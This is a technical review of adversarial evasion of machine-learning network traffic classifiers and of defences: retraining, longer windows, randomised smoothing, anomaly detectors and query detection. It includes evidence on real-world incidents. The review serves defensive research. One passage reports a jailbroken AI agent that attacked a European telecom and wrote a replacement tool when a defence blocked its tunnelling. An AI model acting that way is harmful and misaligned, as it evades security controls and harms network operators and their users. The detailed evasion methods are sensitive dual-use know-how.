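The test against Amoeba was fairly hard because Jin and Apostolaki trained a new Amoeba agent for each hardened model. An old agent would have kept targeting weaknesses that the fine-tuning had already removed.

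Models trained on Amoeba's flows became more robust mostly against Amoeba itself. Jin and Apostolaki suggest that Amoeba repeatedly exploits one weakness and seldom finds others, which is useful for an attacker but gives a defender little variety to train on. Extra data alone helped very little. Flows from NetShare, which generates realistic traffic not designed to mislead a classifier, improved robustness only about a fortieth as much as flows from PANTS.

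An operator that buys its classifier usually can't fine-tune it. The operator could still train its own model, compute flows that mislead that model, and give them to the vendor. In the application task, flows computed to mislead one type of model also misled a different type more than half the time in most combinations.

### Attackers who don't match the training

An operator has to guess what the attacker can do before it can generate training flows. Jin and Apostolaki tested the effect of a wrong guess by hardening a multilayer perceptron and a convolutional network against their usual end-host attacker, then attacking both with 16 other attackers. Some had white-box access and some black-box, and they differed in how much they could delay, pad, add or split packets.

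The hardening also helped against stronger attackers. One could delay, pad and add twice as much as the attacker used in training, and could also split packets. Against this attacker, the hardened perceptron was 72% more robust than the original.

Jin and Apostolaki attribute this to the features a model relies on. Some features match a class only by coincidence in the training data, and an attacker can change them without changing what the flow does. Training on misleading flows leads the model to give such features less weight, which should help against anyone who exploits them. The explanation is plausible, but the test covered only two models on one task and didn't measure which features they used. Some attacks still succeeded against every hardened model, and Jin and Apostolaki don't claim that the models would resist every attack.

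### What hardening did to accuracy

For each task, the next table gives the lowest and highest accuracy of the four models on unaltered traffic. The hardened figures cover models trained against in-path attackers as well as end-host attackers.

| Task | Original models | Hardened models |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying applications | 76.7–82.1% | 74.0–81.4% |
| Detecting VPN traffic | 89.0–94.0% | 86.0–93.8% |
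| Inferring video resolution | 78.2–82.2% | 79.0–81.7% |

Hardening made some models less accurate, although Jin and Apostolaki conclude that accuracy doesn't drop. The top of each range fell by less than a point, which supports their conclusion. But every original VPN model was at least 89.0% accurate, so the hardened one at 86.0% must have lost at least three points. By the same reasoning, at least one application classifier lost at least 2.7 points. The ranges don't show which models these were or how many others lost accuracy.

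An operator that only sorts traffic into queues might accept three more errors per hundred flows in exchange for halving the attack success rate. For an intrusion detection system, the same increase in errors could be disastrous. The hypothetical detector from the previous section checks 10 million flows a day, almost all of them benign, so three more errors per hundred could mean 300,000 more false alarms a day. Average accuracy on a roughly balanced test set wouldn't reveal this.

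### Four rounds of retraining on both sides

An attacker can retrain too. Wu and colleagues tested NetGuise against a censor's classifier over repeated rounds on the VANT data. In each round, they trained a new NetGuise from scratch and used it to disguise flows. They gave the disguised flows their true labels, sampled as many as there were flows in the original training data, and trained a new classifier on the combined set. They then tested NetGuise against the new classifier.

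They did the same for three other methods, including PANTS-BB, their version of PANTS that uses a surrogate. The table shows how often each method obtained the chosen label.

| Method | Before retraining | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NetGuise | 82.4% | 62.8% | 52.4% | 46.8% | 43.5% |
| PANTS-BB | 61.5% | 32.8% | 23.5% | 19.4% | 17.8% |
| Amoeba | 60.1% | 28.5% | 20.8% | 17.2% | 15.8% |
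| BAP | 18.4% | 8.2% | 5.5% | 4.8% | 4.5% |

Retraining cut the success of each of the three older methods by more than two-thirds. BAP's perturbations don't depend on the flow they are added to, so they vary little and are easy for a classifier to learn. NetGuise adapts each disguise to the source flow and a reference flow, and Wu and colleagues believe this variety makes it harder to cover in retraining.

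The classifier gained less with each round. NetGuise's success rate fell by 19.6 percentage points in the first round, then by 10.4, 5.6 and 3.3. If the drops kept shrinking at that pace, the rate would level off at around 39%, though four rounds are too few to be confident about this. An attacker satisfied with any wrong label did better, succeeding 55.5% of the time after the last round.

NetGuise had access to the whole traffic window in this experiment. Wu and colleagues didn't retrain classifiers against the much weaker packet-by-packet version, so their results don't show how much retraining would help against a live attacker.

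Two details of the procedure affect the results in opposite directions. As Wu and colleagues describe it, they add disguised versions of the test flows to the training data, so from the first retraining onwards the classifier has trained on earlier disguises of the same flows it has to recognise. An operator could hardly arrange this. But each new classifier trains on disguises from the latest round only, whereas an operator would presumably keep the old ones as well.

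The operator would also need the true labels of the disguised flows. It can't rely on its classifier's labels, because they are wrong for the flows that evaded detection, and retraining on them would reinforce the errors. It would have to generate disguised flows itself with a tool such as PANTS, or find out later what the misclassified flows really were.

Wu and colleagues warn that a classifier retrained this way may start to mislabel legitimate traffic that resembles the disguised flows. That seems likely for voice calls padded to the size of streaming packets. They don't report the retrained classifiers' accuracy on ordinary traffic, so we can't tell how much accuracy, if any, was lost in bringing NetGuise down to 43.5%.

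### Waiting longer

NetGuise alters only the first 30 packets, so Wu and colleagues also tested classifiers that wait for 50 or 100 packets. Other classifiers kept the 30-packet window but dropped some of the features. F1 on ordinary traffic here is the equally weighted average over the five classes.

| Classifier's input | F1 on ordinary traffic | Chosen label | Any wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
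| 30 packets, all features | 97.2% | 82.4% | 90.2% |
| 50 packets, all features | 98.8% | 43.6% | 68.7% |
| 100 packets, all features | 97.7% | 26.1% | 46.4% |
| 30 packets, directions and gaps | 62.1% | 42.3% | 56.4% |
| 30 packets, directions only | 41.5% | 2.74% | 7.41% |

Making the classifier wait for 20 more packets reduced targeted evasion about as much as four rounds of retraining did, and slightly improved accuracy on ordinary traffic. The later packets are unaltered and still carry the original application's patterns.

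That is also the weakness of the test, because an attacker who knows that the operator waits for 100 packets would disguise 100 packets. A tunnel can keep padding and delaying packets for as long as the connection lasts, and the padding budget grows with the amount of traffic. The attacker would have to send more extra bytes and keep the disguise convincing for longer. Wu and colleagues didn't test how often this would work, so the fall from 82.4% to 26.1% applies only to attackers who stop too early.

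Classifying a flow from 100 packets instead of 30 takes more time and memory. A video call with a mean gap of 20 milliseconds between packets takes about 0.6 seconds to send 30 packets and 2 seconds to send 100, and it has no priority label until then. Short flows may end before they are classified. Storing the sizes, directions and gaps of 100 packets also takes more than three times as much memory per flow.

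Ordinary accuracy tests give an operator little reason to accept these drawbacks. In a separate comparison by Wu and colleagues, three of four classifiers were 0.5 to 4.5 percentage points less accurate with 100 packets than with 30. An operator that chose its window by accuracy alone would probably settle on 30 to 50 packets and not find out how much protection a longer window might give.

### Using fewer features

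When Wu and colleagues removed packet sizes from the classifier's input, NetGuise could rely only on delay, and its targeted attacks succeeded about half as often. But the classifier's F1 on ordinary traffic dropped from 97.2% to 62.1%, which would make it useless for many purposes.

A classifier that used only packet directions was almost immune to NetGuise, which can't change them. The disguised flow and the original are identical to this classifier, so the remaining 2.74% must be errors it would have made anyway. However, it classified ordinary traffic poorly, with an F1 of 41.5%.

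Even this protection depends on what the attacker can do. A tunnel pair that also sent dummy packets could change the sequence of packet directions, as BAP did against a website classifier.

Removing a feature is therefore rather crude. PANTS's fine-tuning keeps all the features, and training adjusts how much the classifier relies on each. In the published results, this reduces accuracy far less than removing features does, although a direct comparison would have to use the same data and the same attacker.

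### Distillation

Defensive distillation is an older way to harden a neural network. It begins with a model that produces a raw score *z*ᵢ for each class, which training converts into probabilities by

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*).

A high temperature *T* makes the probabilities more even. A second model learns to reproduce these softer probabilities instead of plain labels, also at high temperature. When the operator runs it with *T* = 1, its raw scores are far enough apart to give one class a probability of nearly 1. Small changes to the input then hardly change the loss, so the gradient is close to zero and gives methods such as PGD little guidance.

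Chiejina and colleagues tried defensive distillation in their O-RAN experiments, although Carlini and Wagner had already broken it in image recognition with an attack that used the classifier's raw scores. Distillation hides the gradient, which makes misleading inputs harder to find but does not remove them.

A defence that stops one attack can fail against the next, and a low attack success rate in tests may only mean that the attack was weak. This is the main argument for trying to prove robustness.

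### A proof from random noise

A proof must cover every permitted change, including changes no attack has found. Exact methods can do this for small models, but *Cert-SSB* (2025), a paper on defences against triggers hidden during training, explains that they scale poorly to large neural networks. Randomised smoothing is the more practical alternative. It adds random noise to the input many times and uses the model's most frequent prediction.

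For a traffic classifier, the operator could make 1,000 copies of a flow's list of packet sizes and add noise to each number in each copy. The packets themselves stay as they are. The classifier labels all the copies, and the label with the most votes wins. If the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation *s*, no change to the list shorter than

*R* = (*s*/2) · (*q*(*p*_A) − *q*(*p*_B))

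can alter the result. *p*_A is the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, *p*_B is the probability of the runner-up, and *q* is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squares, as with ordinary distances.

Moving the input by a distance *d* moves its cloud of noisy copies by *d*. If *d* is small compared with *s*, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so each label's probability can change only by a limited amount, whatever the model. In the worst case, the top label's probability falls to Φ(*q*(*p*_A) − *d*/*s*) and the runner-up's rises to Φ(*q*(*p*_B) + *d*/*s*), where Φ is the normal distribution function. Setting the two equal and solving for *d* gives the formula for *R*.

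Suppose *s* is 50 bytes, and the winner and runner-up have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Then *q*(0.9) is 1.28 and *q*(0.1) is −1.28, so *R* is about 64 bytes. After a change of 32 bytes, the winner is still guaranteed at least 74% of the votes. At 64 bytes, that minimum falls to 50%, and the winner is no longer guaranteed to win. The attacker can reach 64 bytes by padding one packet by 64 bytes, or 16 packets by 16 bytes each, since √(16 × 16²) = 64.

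That is small compared with the budgets in the attacks. Thirty voice packets of 196 bytes each can take a total of 1,764 bytes of padding under the 30% limit in NetGuise's tests. Spreading this evenly adds 59 bytes to each packet, a change of length 322 bytes, and spreading the full budget less evenly makes the change longer. With the same probabilities, a certificate for 322 bytes would need noise with a standard deviation of about 250 bytes. That is more than the average size of a voice packet, so the noise would hide most of the differences the classifier relies on.

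The radius also grows when a larger share of the copies get the same label, but the operator can only estimate the label probabilities from a limited number of copies. The table assumes the best case, in which every copy gets the same label, and 99.9% confidence in the certificate.

| Noisy copies | Winner's probability is at least | Radius with *s* = 50 bytes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.3% | 75 bytes |
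| 1,000 | 99.3% | 123 bytes |
| 10,000 | 99.93% | 160 bytes |

Using a hundred times as many copies only about doubles the radius, and the operator has to run the model once for every copy. The campus network in the trial by Babaria and colleagues carried an average of 38 flows per second, so 1,000 copies of each flow would require 38,000 model runs per second. An operator could limit certificates to a test set, but the live classifier would still need enough copies of each flow to take a vote.

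### Models have to learn to handle the noise

Noise can also make a good model fail if its training data contained none. Researchers therefore add noise during training. They report certified accuracy, the share of test flows that the smoothed model labels correctly and certifies up to a given radius.

The amount of noise in training can greatly affect how well smoothing works. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, July 2026) applied smoothing to detectors built from large language models. On RT-IoT2022, a dataset of traffic from connected devices, the method failed with the default fine-tuning. With more noise in the training data, certified accuracy recovered to 76% for a detector based on LLaMA3-8B and 69% for one based on Qwen3-8B.

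At the certified radius, up to 24% and 31% of the test flows, respectively, could be misclassified. Some of these are misclassified even without an attack, and others may be safe but uncertified. The models have about 8 billion parameters each, so running them repeatedly for every flow on a busy link looks unrealistic, but they might suit a system that examines a small number of suspicious flows.

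### Certificates for features and for packets

A certificate for packet sizes doesn't cover delay or added packets. BARS, an earlier method for traffic analysis, adds noise to the features and fits the shape and scale of that noise to the model. It can therefore certify models that use computed features, such as the mean packet length or the longest gap.

Jin and Apostolaki object that a guarantee against changes to the feature vector isn't a guarantee against the changes an attacker can make to traffic. One well-placed dummy packet can move the feature vector outside the certified region, and the region includes many vectors that no attacker could send. An operator therefore can't tell from such a certificate how many packets an attacker can delay or add before the guarantee no longer holds.

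They also argue that certified robustness falls short of what adversarial training achieves in tests, and that test results better reflect the real risk. But tests give a lower bound on the attacker's worst-case success rate and certificates give an upper bound, so an operator would learn more from having both. For example, if PANTS misled a classifier on 20% of flows and certificates covered 55% against the same attacker, the true worst case would lie between 20% and 45%.

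*CertTA* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) answered part of the objection with certificates that apply to packets. The method covers padding, delay and inserted packets together, and it generates noisy copies that account for these changes. It was tested on two datasets with six models, whose inputs ranged from flow statistics to raw bytes. The attacks included Amoeba, a method based on a generative network and one that models the disguise explicitly. CertTA gave much stronger guarantees than BARS, ordinary randomised smoothing and RS-Del, and Yan and colleagues describe the loss of performance on clean traffic as "very minimal".

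Inserted packets change the length of the list, so the distance in the formula above no longer applies. RS-Del handles insertions by randomly deleting parts of the input from each copy. If each packet is deleted with probability *h*, all *k* inserted packets disappear from a copy with probability *h*ᵏ, leaving a normal copy of the original flow. The winning label therefore keeps at least *h*ᵏ · *p*_A of the votes, and still wins as long as this share exceeds one half.

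With *h* = 0.9 and *p*_A = 0.95, this simple bound covers up to six inserted packets. The end-host attacker in PANTS's tests could add 20, and covering all 20 would require deleting about 97% of packets. A 400-packet flow would keep about 13 packets, which might be enough to recognise some applications, but a 30-packet flow would keep about one. Early-stage classifiers are therefore the hardest to certify against inserted packets, at least by this method.

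An attacker can always change the traffic by more than the certified size, so Yan and colleagues combined their certified models with anomaly detectors, which are more likely to flag changes that large.

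## Can manipulated traffic be detected?

Retraining and certificates make the classifier harder to mislead. An operator can also leave the classifier unchanged and add a second model that checks whether each input looks normal, an approach called anomaly detection. This model raises an alarm when packet sizes, timings or reported measurements are unlike those in ordinary traffic. It doesn't have to tell a game from a download. The operator can train it on normal inputs alone, without examples of every attack.

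### Reconstruction error

Many anomaly detectors use an autoencoder, a neural network with two halves. The encoder compresses an input into fewer numbers, and the decoder tries to rebuild the input from them. Training on normal data reduces the reconstruction error

*e*(*x*) = (1/*n*) · Σ (*x*ᵢ − *x̂*ᵢ)²,

where *x*ᵢ are the *n* numbers in the input and *x̂*ᵢ are the rebuilt ones. The compressed version has no room for every detail, so the network has to rely on patterns in normal data, such as two measurements that rise together. It rebuilds an input badly if the input breaks those patterns. The operator picks a threshold *T* and treats any input with an error of *T* or more as suspicious.

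Suppose a cell reports how many phones it serves and its total data rate, and honest reports show about 2 Mb/s per phone. A simple autoencoder could compress each pair to one number, its position along that line. It would rebuild an honest report of 10 phones and 22 Mb/s as 10.8 phones and 21.6 Mb/s, an error of 0.4. If the cell falsely claimed 60 Mb/s for its 10 phones, the nearest point on the line would be 26 phones and 52 Mb/s, and the error would be 160. A threshold of 5 separates the two easily. (A real system would rescale the measurements first.)

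### MARRS, one cell at a time

Aizikovich and colleagues built a detector called MARRS for cells that falsify their reports, as in their APATE attack. It works in four steps:

1. For each cell, MARRS collects 11 measurements over a short time window, including throughput, the number of phones served, arrivals and departures, and signal quality. A recurrent autoencoder for that cell compresses them into a state *h*ᵢ.
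2. MARRS joins this state to the average state of the other cells, giving *u*ᵢ = [*h*ᵢ, Σⱼ≠ᵢ *h*ⱼ / (*n* − 1)] for a network of *n* cells.
3. A second autoencoder for the same cell takes *u*ᵢ and tries to rebuild the original 11 measurements.
4. If the reconstruction error reaches the threshold, MARRS labels the report untrusted.

The second step lets MARRS compare a cell with those around it. If a network has 50 phones and the other cells report 40 of them, a report of 30 from the remaining cell is inconsistent with the total, even if its data rate is plausible.

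Aizikovich and colleagues trained MARRS on 10,531 records of honest reports from their simulated network, then tested it on APATE in the same simulator. It reached 99.2% accuracy and an F1 score of 0.978. It caught every malicious window, and 95.8% of its alarms were real. Those figures imply that about 18% of the test windows were malicious and that MARRS wrongly flagged about 1% of the honest ones. Two standard anomaly detectors, an isolation forest and a one-class support vector machine, caught nearly as many malicious windows, but only slightly more than half of their alarms were real.

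It's less clear how much the shared states and the second reconstruction contribute. With only the first autoencoders, the published F1 score is 0.964, not far below the full system's. The 91.7% accuracy given for that version can't be right, because a detector that catches every attack, and for which 93.2% of alarms are real, must be at least 93.2% accurate.

The simulated phones moved at random, so the unmanipulated data had no rush hours, football matches or equipment faults, all of which an autoencoder could flag as abnormal. Aizikovich and colleagues also set the threshold to maximise F1, which requires labelled examples of an attack. An operator without them would have to choose the threshold another way. It would also need unmanipulated training data from every cell, because if a cell had sent false data from the start, its autoencoder would learn to treat that data as normal.

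### When manipulation is rare

On a real network, far fewer than 18% of inputs would be manipulated. Suppose the share is 1 in 1,000, and a detector catches 99% of manipulated inputs and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Out of a million inputs, it would catch 990 of the 1,000 manipulated ones and wrongly flag 9,990 of the 999,000 genuine ones. Only about 9% of its 10,980 alarms would be correct.

In general, if a share π of inputs is manipulated, *d* is the share of those that the detector catches and *a* is the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

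π*d* / (π*d* + (1 − π)*a*).

| Share of inputs manipulated | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| 18% | 96% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 9% |
| 0.01% | 1% |

The detector is the same in every row. If 1 input in 1,000 is manipulated, the operator would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.1% for half of the alarms to be real.

How much false alarms matter depends on what the operator does with them. If an alarm only moves a flow from the priority queue to ordinary service, a 1% false-alarm rate means one game in a hundred loses its priority. If an analyst has to investigate each alarm, the same rate is probably unworkable, because a network with 1,000 cells that each sent one report a second would produce about 860,000 false alarms a day.

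Aizikovich and colleagues reduce false alarms by judging several windows together. In one version, MARRS marks a cell as untrustworthy only if most windows in a sequence exceed the threshold. If false alarms were independent and occurred in 1% of windows, three or more would occur in a sequence of five only about once in 100,000 sequences. In the tests, every sequence rule they tried eliminated false alarms, but apparently some attacks were missed as a result. In practice, false alarms would often come in runs, since a crowd at a stadium affects many windows in a row. The method also works only if the attack lasts for several windows. The detector may have only one chance to catch a disguised flow that ends after 30 packets.

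### Learning what manipulation looks like

A detector can also train on manipulated examples. Huda Alatawi tested this in *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* with 6.3 million flow records covering 20 kinds of attack. Alatawi used eight methods to compute perturbations on one neural network, the surrogate, then tried the altered flows on the surrogate and 14 other intrusion detectors.

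The perturbations transferred much better with some attack methods than with others. PGD, the single-step gradient method and DeepFool had median success rates of 82 to 88% across the detectors. HopSkipJump averaged 53%, one version of Carlini and Wagner's attack averaged 47%, and the other three methods did worse.

The abstract gives an average success rate of 41% before any defence, but the body of the paper gives 56%. The higher figure fits the other results. On average, the detectors recognised 87% of unaltered attacks, but only 67% of all attacks once the test set included altered ones, so about 55% of the altered flows got through. By the same calculation, about 71% got past a random forest and about 25% got past LightGBM, which also uses decision trees but trains each new tree to correct the errors of the earlier ones.

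The proposed detector, AR-NIDS, combines many LightGBM models to label traffic as normal, attack or adversarial (an attack altered to evade detection). A second model then predicts which method altered the attack. AR-NIDS reduced the average success rate of the eight methods to 3%. ZOO succeeded 27% of the time, and the other seven never succeeded.

Alatawi doesn't report a separate false-alarm rate. The detector's balanced accuracy (the share of each class it labels correctly, averaged across classes) and average F1 score were both 98%. With those scores, it could wrongly flag up to about 2% of normal flows. At that rate, a network with 10 million flows a day could have 200,000 false alarms.

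The 3% probably also overstates how well AR-NIDS would do against real traffic. All the perturbations changed feature values, and Alatawi describes the study as a test of features rather than of packets an attacker could send. Such changes can produce impossible values, such as fractional packet counts, which a decision tree could learn to recognise. The training and test flows also came from the same eight methods with the same settings. The second model identified the method correctly 97% of the time, and perfectly or almost perfectly for four of them, so each method evidently leaves a recognisable trace, but a new method might leave a different one.

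### Several models that vote

Alatawi also tried having several ordinary detectors vote, which didn't help. With a simple majority vote, 60% of altered flows still got through. A perturbation that moves a flow towards "normal" in one detector often does the same in the others, so the detectors make the same mistake.

Zhang, Costa-Pérez and Patras had more success with voting in *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems and Defense Mechanisms*, an extended version of a 2020 workshop paper. They trained three neural networks of different designs on 16.8 million flows and attacked them with five black-box methods that needed only the network's output label. The attacker could alter 22 features, mostly related to timing, by up to 20% each. The attacks succeeded up to 35.7% of the time. Between 22% and 90% of the flows that misled one network also misled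 another, depending on the pair.

Zhang and colleagues then labelled a flow benign only if all three networks agreed. They reran the five attacks directly against this vote, and the average success rate fell to 11%, from 27% against the single networks. The rule is stricter than a majority vote because any one network can raise an alarm, yet the false alarm rate rose only from about 0.6% to 0.7% of benign flows. After adversarial training of all three networks, it rose to about 1.1%.

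*Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation* (2026), a study of connected devices, found a smaller benefit from combining evidence. Four detectors recognised between 49% and 64% of disguised attacks on average, and between 60% and 70% with a defence that used Bayesian rules to combine evidence. For one pairing of detector and surrogate, the defence reduced detection from 50% to 39%.

### Looking for the attacker's experiments

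Many black-box attacks begin with a long series of trial flows, each slightly different from the last. Zhang and colleagues proposed looking for this series instead of for the finished disguise. Their query detector works as follows:

1. A neural network reduces each flow to three numbers. Its training puts similar flows close together and dissimilar flows far apart.
2. For each source address, the detector stores the three numbers for up to 500 recent flows.
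3. When a new flow arrives, the detector computes its average distance to the 200 most similar flows in the store.
4. If that average is below a threshold, the operator can block the address.

Four of the five attacks triggered an alarm at the 201st query, the earliest possible, and the fifth by about the 208th. Most of these attacks needed thousands of queries to disguise one flow, and HopSkipJump averaged around 54,000. Combined with adversarial training, query detection reduced the success rate to about 6% for four attacks and to zero for the fifth. Most of the flows that still got through needed only one query, because the classifiers mislabeled them even without any changes.

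An attacker can avoid this detector by spreading the queries over many addresses. HopSkipJump's 54,000 queries would need about 270 addresses at 200 queries each, which is the size of a small botnet. NetMasquerade usually needed 1,000 to 2,000 test flows, so five to ten addresses might be enough. The attacker could also send about three unrelated flows for every two queries, so that the store never holds 200 similar queries. An attacker who practises on a surrogate, as NetGuise does, sends the operator no queries.

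Shared addresses are also a problem, because hundreds of subscribers behind one address may use the same messaging app and produce similar flows. Zhang and colleagues measured no false alarms, but they simulated the ordinary traffic by replaying their training data.

### Hiding what the attacker needs to know

Miermont and colleagues suggest making attacks on capacity forecasters harder to plan. The attacker they describe has to predict a cell's load before deciding whether to add or remove traffic, so an operator could limit who can read the load measurements or add noise to the copies that others receive. Poorer data would also make it harder to train a surrogate of the forecaster.

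They didn't test either measure, although less accurate predictions weakened the attack in their experiments. Blurring the operator's data feed would mostly hinder attackers who depend on it, since an attacker can also estimate the load from the base station's unencrypted control channels.

Miermont and colleagues also suggest monitoring the measurements for manipulation as they arrive. They note that early detectors for time series were mostly designed for two gradient attacks, and that researchers still need to find out how well such defences work on live forecasts.

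### Attackers who know about the detector

An attacker who knows about a detector can treat it as one more condition. Instead of looking only for a perturbation δ that produces the desired label *t*, they look for one that satisfies both

*f*(φ(δ(*p*))) = *t* and *e*(φ(δ(*p*))) < *T*.

A gradient method can account for a detector by subtracting a penalty from the quantity it maximises whenever the reconstruction error is too high. With Amoeba, the attacker could reduce the reward for every alarm. With PANTS, the attacker could run the detector on each finished flow and discard those it flags. PANTS produced up to 180 versions of a flow in some tests. If a detector had an independent 99% chance of catching each of 180 versions, at least one would get through 84% of the time. Versions of the same flow are likely to succeed or fail together, so the real figure could be much lower, but a 99%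 detection rate offers less protection when the attacker can choose which version to send.

With a good detector, the extra condition still limits the attacker to smaller or less useful lies. In the example with two measurements, an attacker whose cell has 10 phones can claim up to 27 Mb/s before the error reaches 5, well short of the intended 60 Mb/s. The attacker could claim 60 Mb/s without an alarm by also claiming 30 phones, but that is the usual 2 Mb/s per phone and might attract nobody.

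The attacker also needs a copy of the detector or a good imitation. To imitate MARRS's detector, a dishonest operator could train an autoencoder on its own cell's past reports, but it would have to guess the states of other operators' cells. This obstacle may be the best argument for sharing states between cells, although nobody seems to have tested it.

| Defence | Attacks used in the test |
|---|---|
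| MARRS | APATE, not adapted to MARRS |
| AR-NIDS | Perturbations computed on a separate neural network |
| Voting by Zhang and colleagues | Five attacks aimed directly at the vote |
| Query detection | The same five methods, not adapted to avoid it |
| Limited or noisy telemetry | None |

*Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) proposes two more detectors and explicitly assumes that the attacker doesn't know about them. *Tracing the Chain* (2026) considers an attacker with a copy of a model that matches related flows, who could make traffic so regular that the model no longer matches it. The paper suggests adding anomaly detection, because very regular traffic would look unlike ordinary remote logins or name lookups. An attacker who also had a copy of the anomaly detector could account for that.

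There is good reason to test whether attackers can also evade detectors of manipulated traffic. Zhang and colleagues point out that Carlini and Wagner had already defeated defences for image classifiers by changing the loss function that the attack optimises. The closest evidence for network traffic is that NetMasquerade got 91.8% of the malicious traffic past Kitsune, which consists of autoencoders, without access to their reconstruction errors.

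## Has this been seen outside the laboratory?

No public report up to December 2026 seems to describe an attacker who computed perturbations and used them to evade a learned classifier in an operator's network. A search of news, operator reports and official sources can easily miss such a case, but telecom industry summaries don't mention one either.

### What the industry reports

Nokia (2026) logged 35 significant incidents at telecom operators and their suppliers during the year. The examples in its announcement include attacks on the signalling links between operators, break-ins through previously unknown flaws in firewalls and routers, and thefts of subscriber data by attackers who had tricked help-desk staff. *Mobile Telecommunications Security Landscape* (2026), from the mobile operators' trade association GSMA, identifies six areas for attention, which include software flaws, supply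 chains and scams but not evasion of machine-learning models.

Attackers often have easier options. Infosecurity Magazine's *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom* describes an AI agent that got into a provider through a flaw that Cisco had fixed in one of its products in August 2026. When a defence blocked the agent's tunnelling tool, the agent wrote a replacement. This was trial and error against a security product, with no sign that the agent had calculated a disguise. Nokia also describes a network in which the operator's own subscribers launched 95% of the recorded flood attacks, and the operator stopped almost none of them, so the attackers had no need for evasion.

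### Why the absence of reports is weak evidence

Successful evasion leaves a wrong label in the operator's records and raises no alarm. Classifiers also make many mistakes on ordinary traffic. Those that Jin and Apostolaki attacked mislabelled between 6 and 23% of unaltered flows, and a few disguised flows would be hard to find among those errors. Even an operator that found one would have little reason to publish it. Nokia's *Threat Intelligence Report 2025* compiled its table of telecom incidents from open sources, and several entries list the attacker as unknown.

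But there would also be no reports if nobody had tried such attacks, or if few operators used a classifier's labels to decide anything important. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that such attacks happen, and a 90% chance that they would go publicly unreported if they did. The absence of reports should then lower the 30% only to about 28%, since 0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7) = 0.28.

### Two tests that sound like incidents

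MITRE, a US research organisation, catalogues attacks on AI systems. One entry concerns a detector of malware control traffic at the security company Palo Alto Networks. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, lists the company's malware detection system as the affected product. PromptRiskDB's *Evasion of Deep Learning Detector for Malware C&C Traffic* classes the case as an exercise. The company's own researchers built a separate model from a published design, trained it on data similar to the production model's, and altered samples until the separate model missed them. The published design recognises malicious web addresses, so the model probably worked on text rather than packet sizes and timing.

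*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews MITRE's catalogue and similar claims. It objects that some of the "real-world" attacks were academic tests without malicious intent, and that it isn't clear who would want to carry out such attacks.

The other test concerns Joy, a free Cisco package that extracts features from flows and includes a classifier for malicious encrypted traffic. *Adversarial Attack on Cisco Joy* (Sreerama, 2023) proposes a black-box attack that makes this classifier worse at telling malicious flows from benign ones. The abstract gives no success rate. Joy's classifier is a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the features into a probability. Its features include the unencrypted opening of an encrypted connection, related DNS lookups and HTTP headers. The sender's software sets many of these values, so malware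 might be able to imitate a browser's without padding or delaying traffic.

The documentation for *Joy* gives little support for Sreerama's claim that millions of networks rely on Joy's approach to classification. It describes the package as intended for research and small networks, and unsuitable for production use. Joy helped with the research behind Cisco's commercial system for analysing encrypted traffic, but isn't directly integrated into the products that implement it. Cisco had trained Joy's classifiers on a small dataset several years earlier, and they don't represent the commercial system's methods or performance. Cisco's *Joy* repository is now deprecated. A successful attack on Joy would therefore show that one old research model is fragile, but would be weak evidence about the systems operators run.

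### Evading hand-written rules

People have evaded simpler classifiers in operators' networks to avoid paying for data. In late 2015 the US operator T-Mobile began to exempt selected video services from data charges. Kakhki, Li and colleagues (2016), in *BingeOn Under the Microscope*, found that the network recognised these services by matching text in web requests and in the opening of encrypted connections, so other traffic containing the same text could also travel free of charge. Also in 2016, a teenager, Jacob Ajit, described browsing ordinary websites on a T-Mobile phone without a data plan, because the network let through addresses that looked like those of speed tests.

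The motive is the same as that of the developer who wants her backups labelled as a game, but the method is much easier. A text rule gives the same answer every time, so anyone who discovers the rule can keep using the trick and share it, whereas a classifier that uses packet sizes and timing may accept one disguised flow and reject the next.

Efforts to evade censorship have produced something closer to a computed perturbation. In late 2021 China's national firewall began to block connections that looked random from the first byte, as the traffic of many circumvention tools does. Mingshi Wu, Sippe and colleagues (2023), in *How the Great Firewall of China Detects and Blocks Fully Encrypted Traffic*, sent test connections and inferred the rules from which ones got through. One rule let a connection pass if the average number of ones per eight-bit byte in its first packet was well above or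 below four, which is about the average for random data. Developers then adjusted their tools' first packets to fall outside the blocked range, and this worked for real users.

So outsiders probed a deployed classifier, identified a feature and its thresholds, and calculated a change that crossed them. But as far as they could tell, the classifier used fixed rules rather than a learned model. Amoeba and NetGuise are designed to evade censors that use learned models, but they have been tested only against classifiers that researchers trained.

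### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Security researchers have long disagreed about how much the mathematical attacks matter. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) argue that attackers use simple tactics and that practitioners have therefore given low priority to defences against computed perturbations. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, and found no incident caused by such perturbations.

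Apruzzese and colleagues also obtained data from a security company's phishing detector, which used deep learning. In July 2022 the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 web pages, and experts had to review them by hand. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. In a small sample of the rest, the researchers found tricks that had been known for decades.

However, the 9,000 would not have included a page that the detector had confidently labelled harmless. A good gradient attack is designed to produce that result, so this sample was poorly suited to finding such attacks. The evidence is also about web pages, where attackers can see what the victim sees.

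Apruzzese and colleagues' argument about the time and money that attacks take seems stronger. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing, and the number of queries doesn't measure the time they spent. Of 88 papers on attacks against machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in dollars. Real systems also have several layers. In Facebook's spam filter, which Apruzzese and colleagues use as an example, the first layers are there to stop attacks at scale, such as long series of queries, so an attacker who can mislead the deep-learning layer might never reach it.

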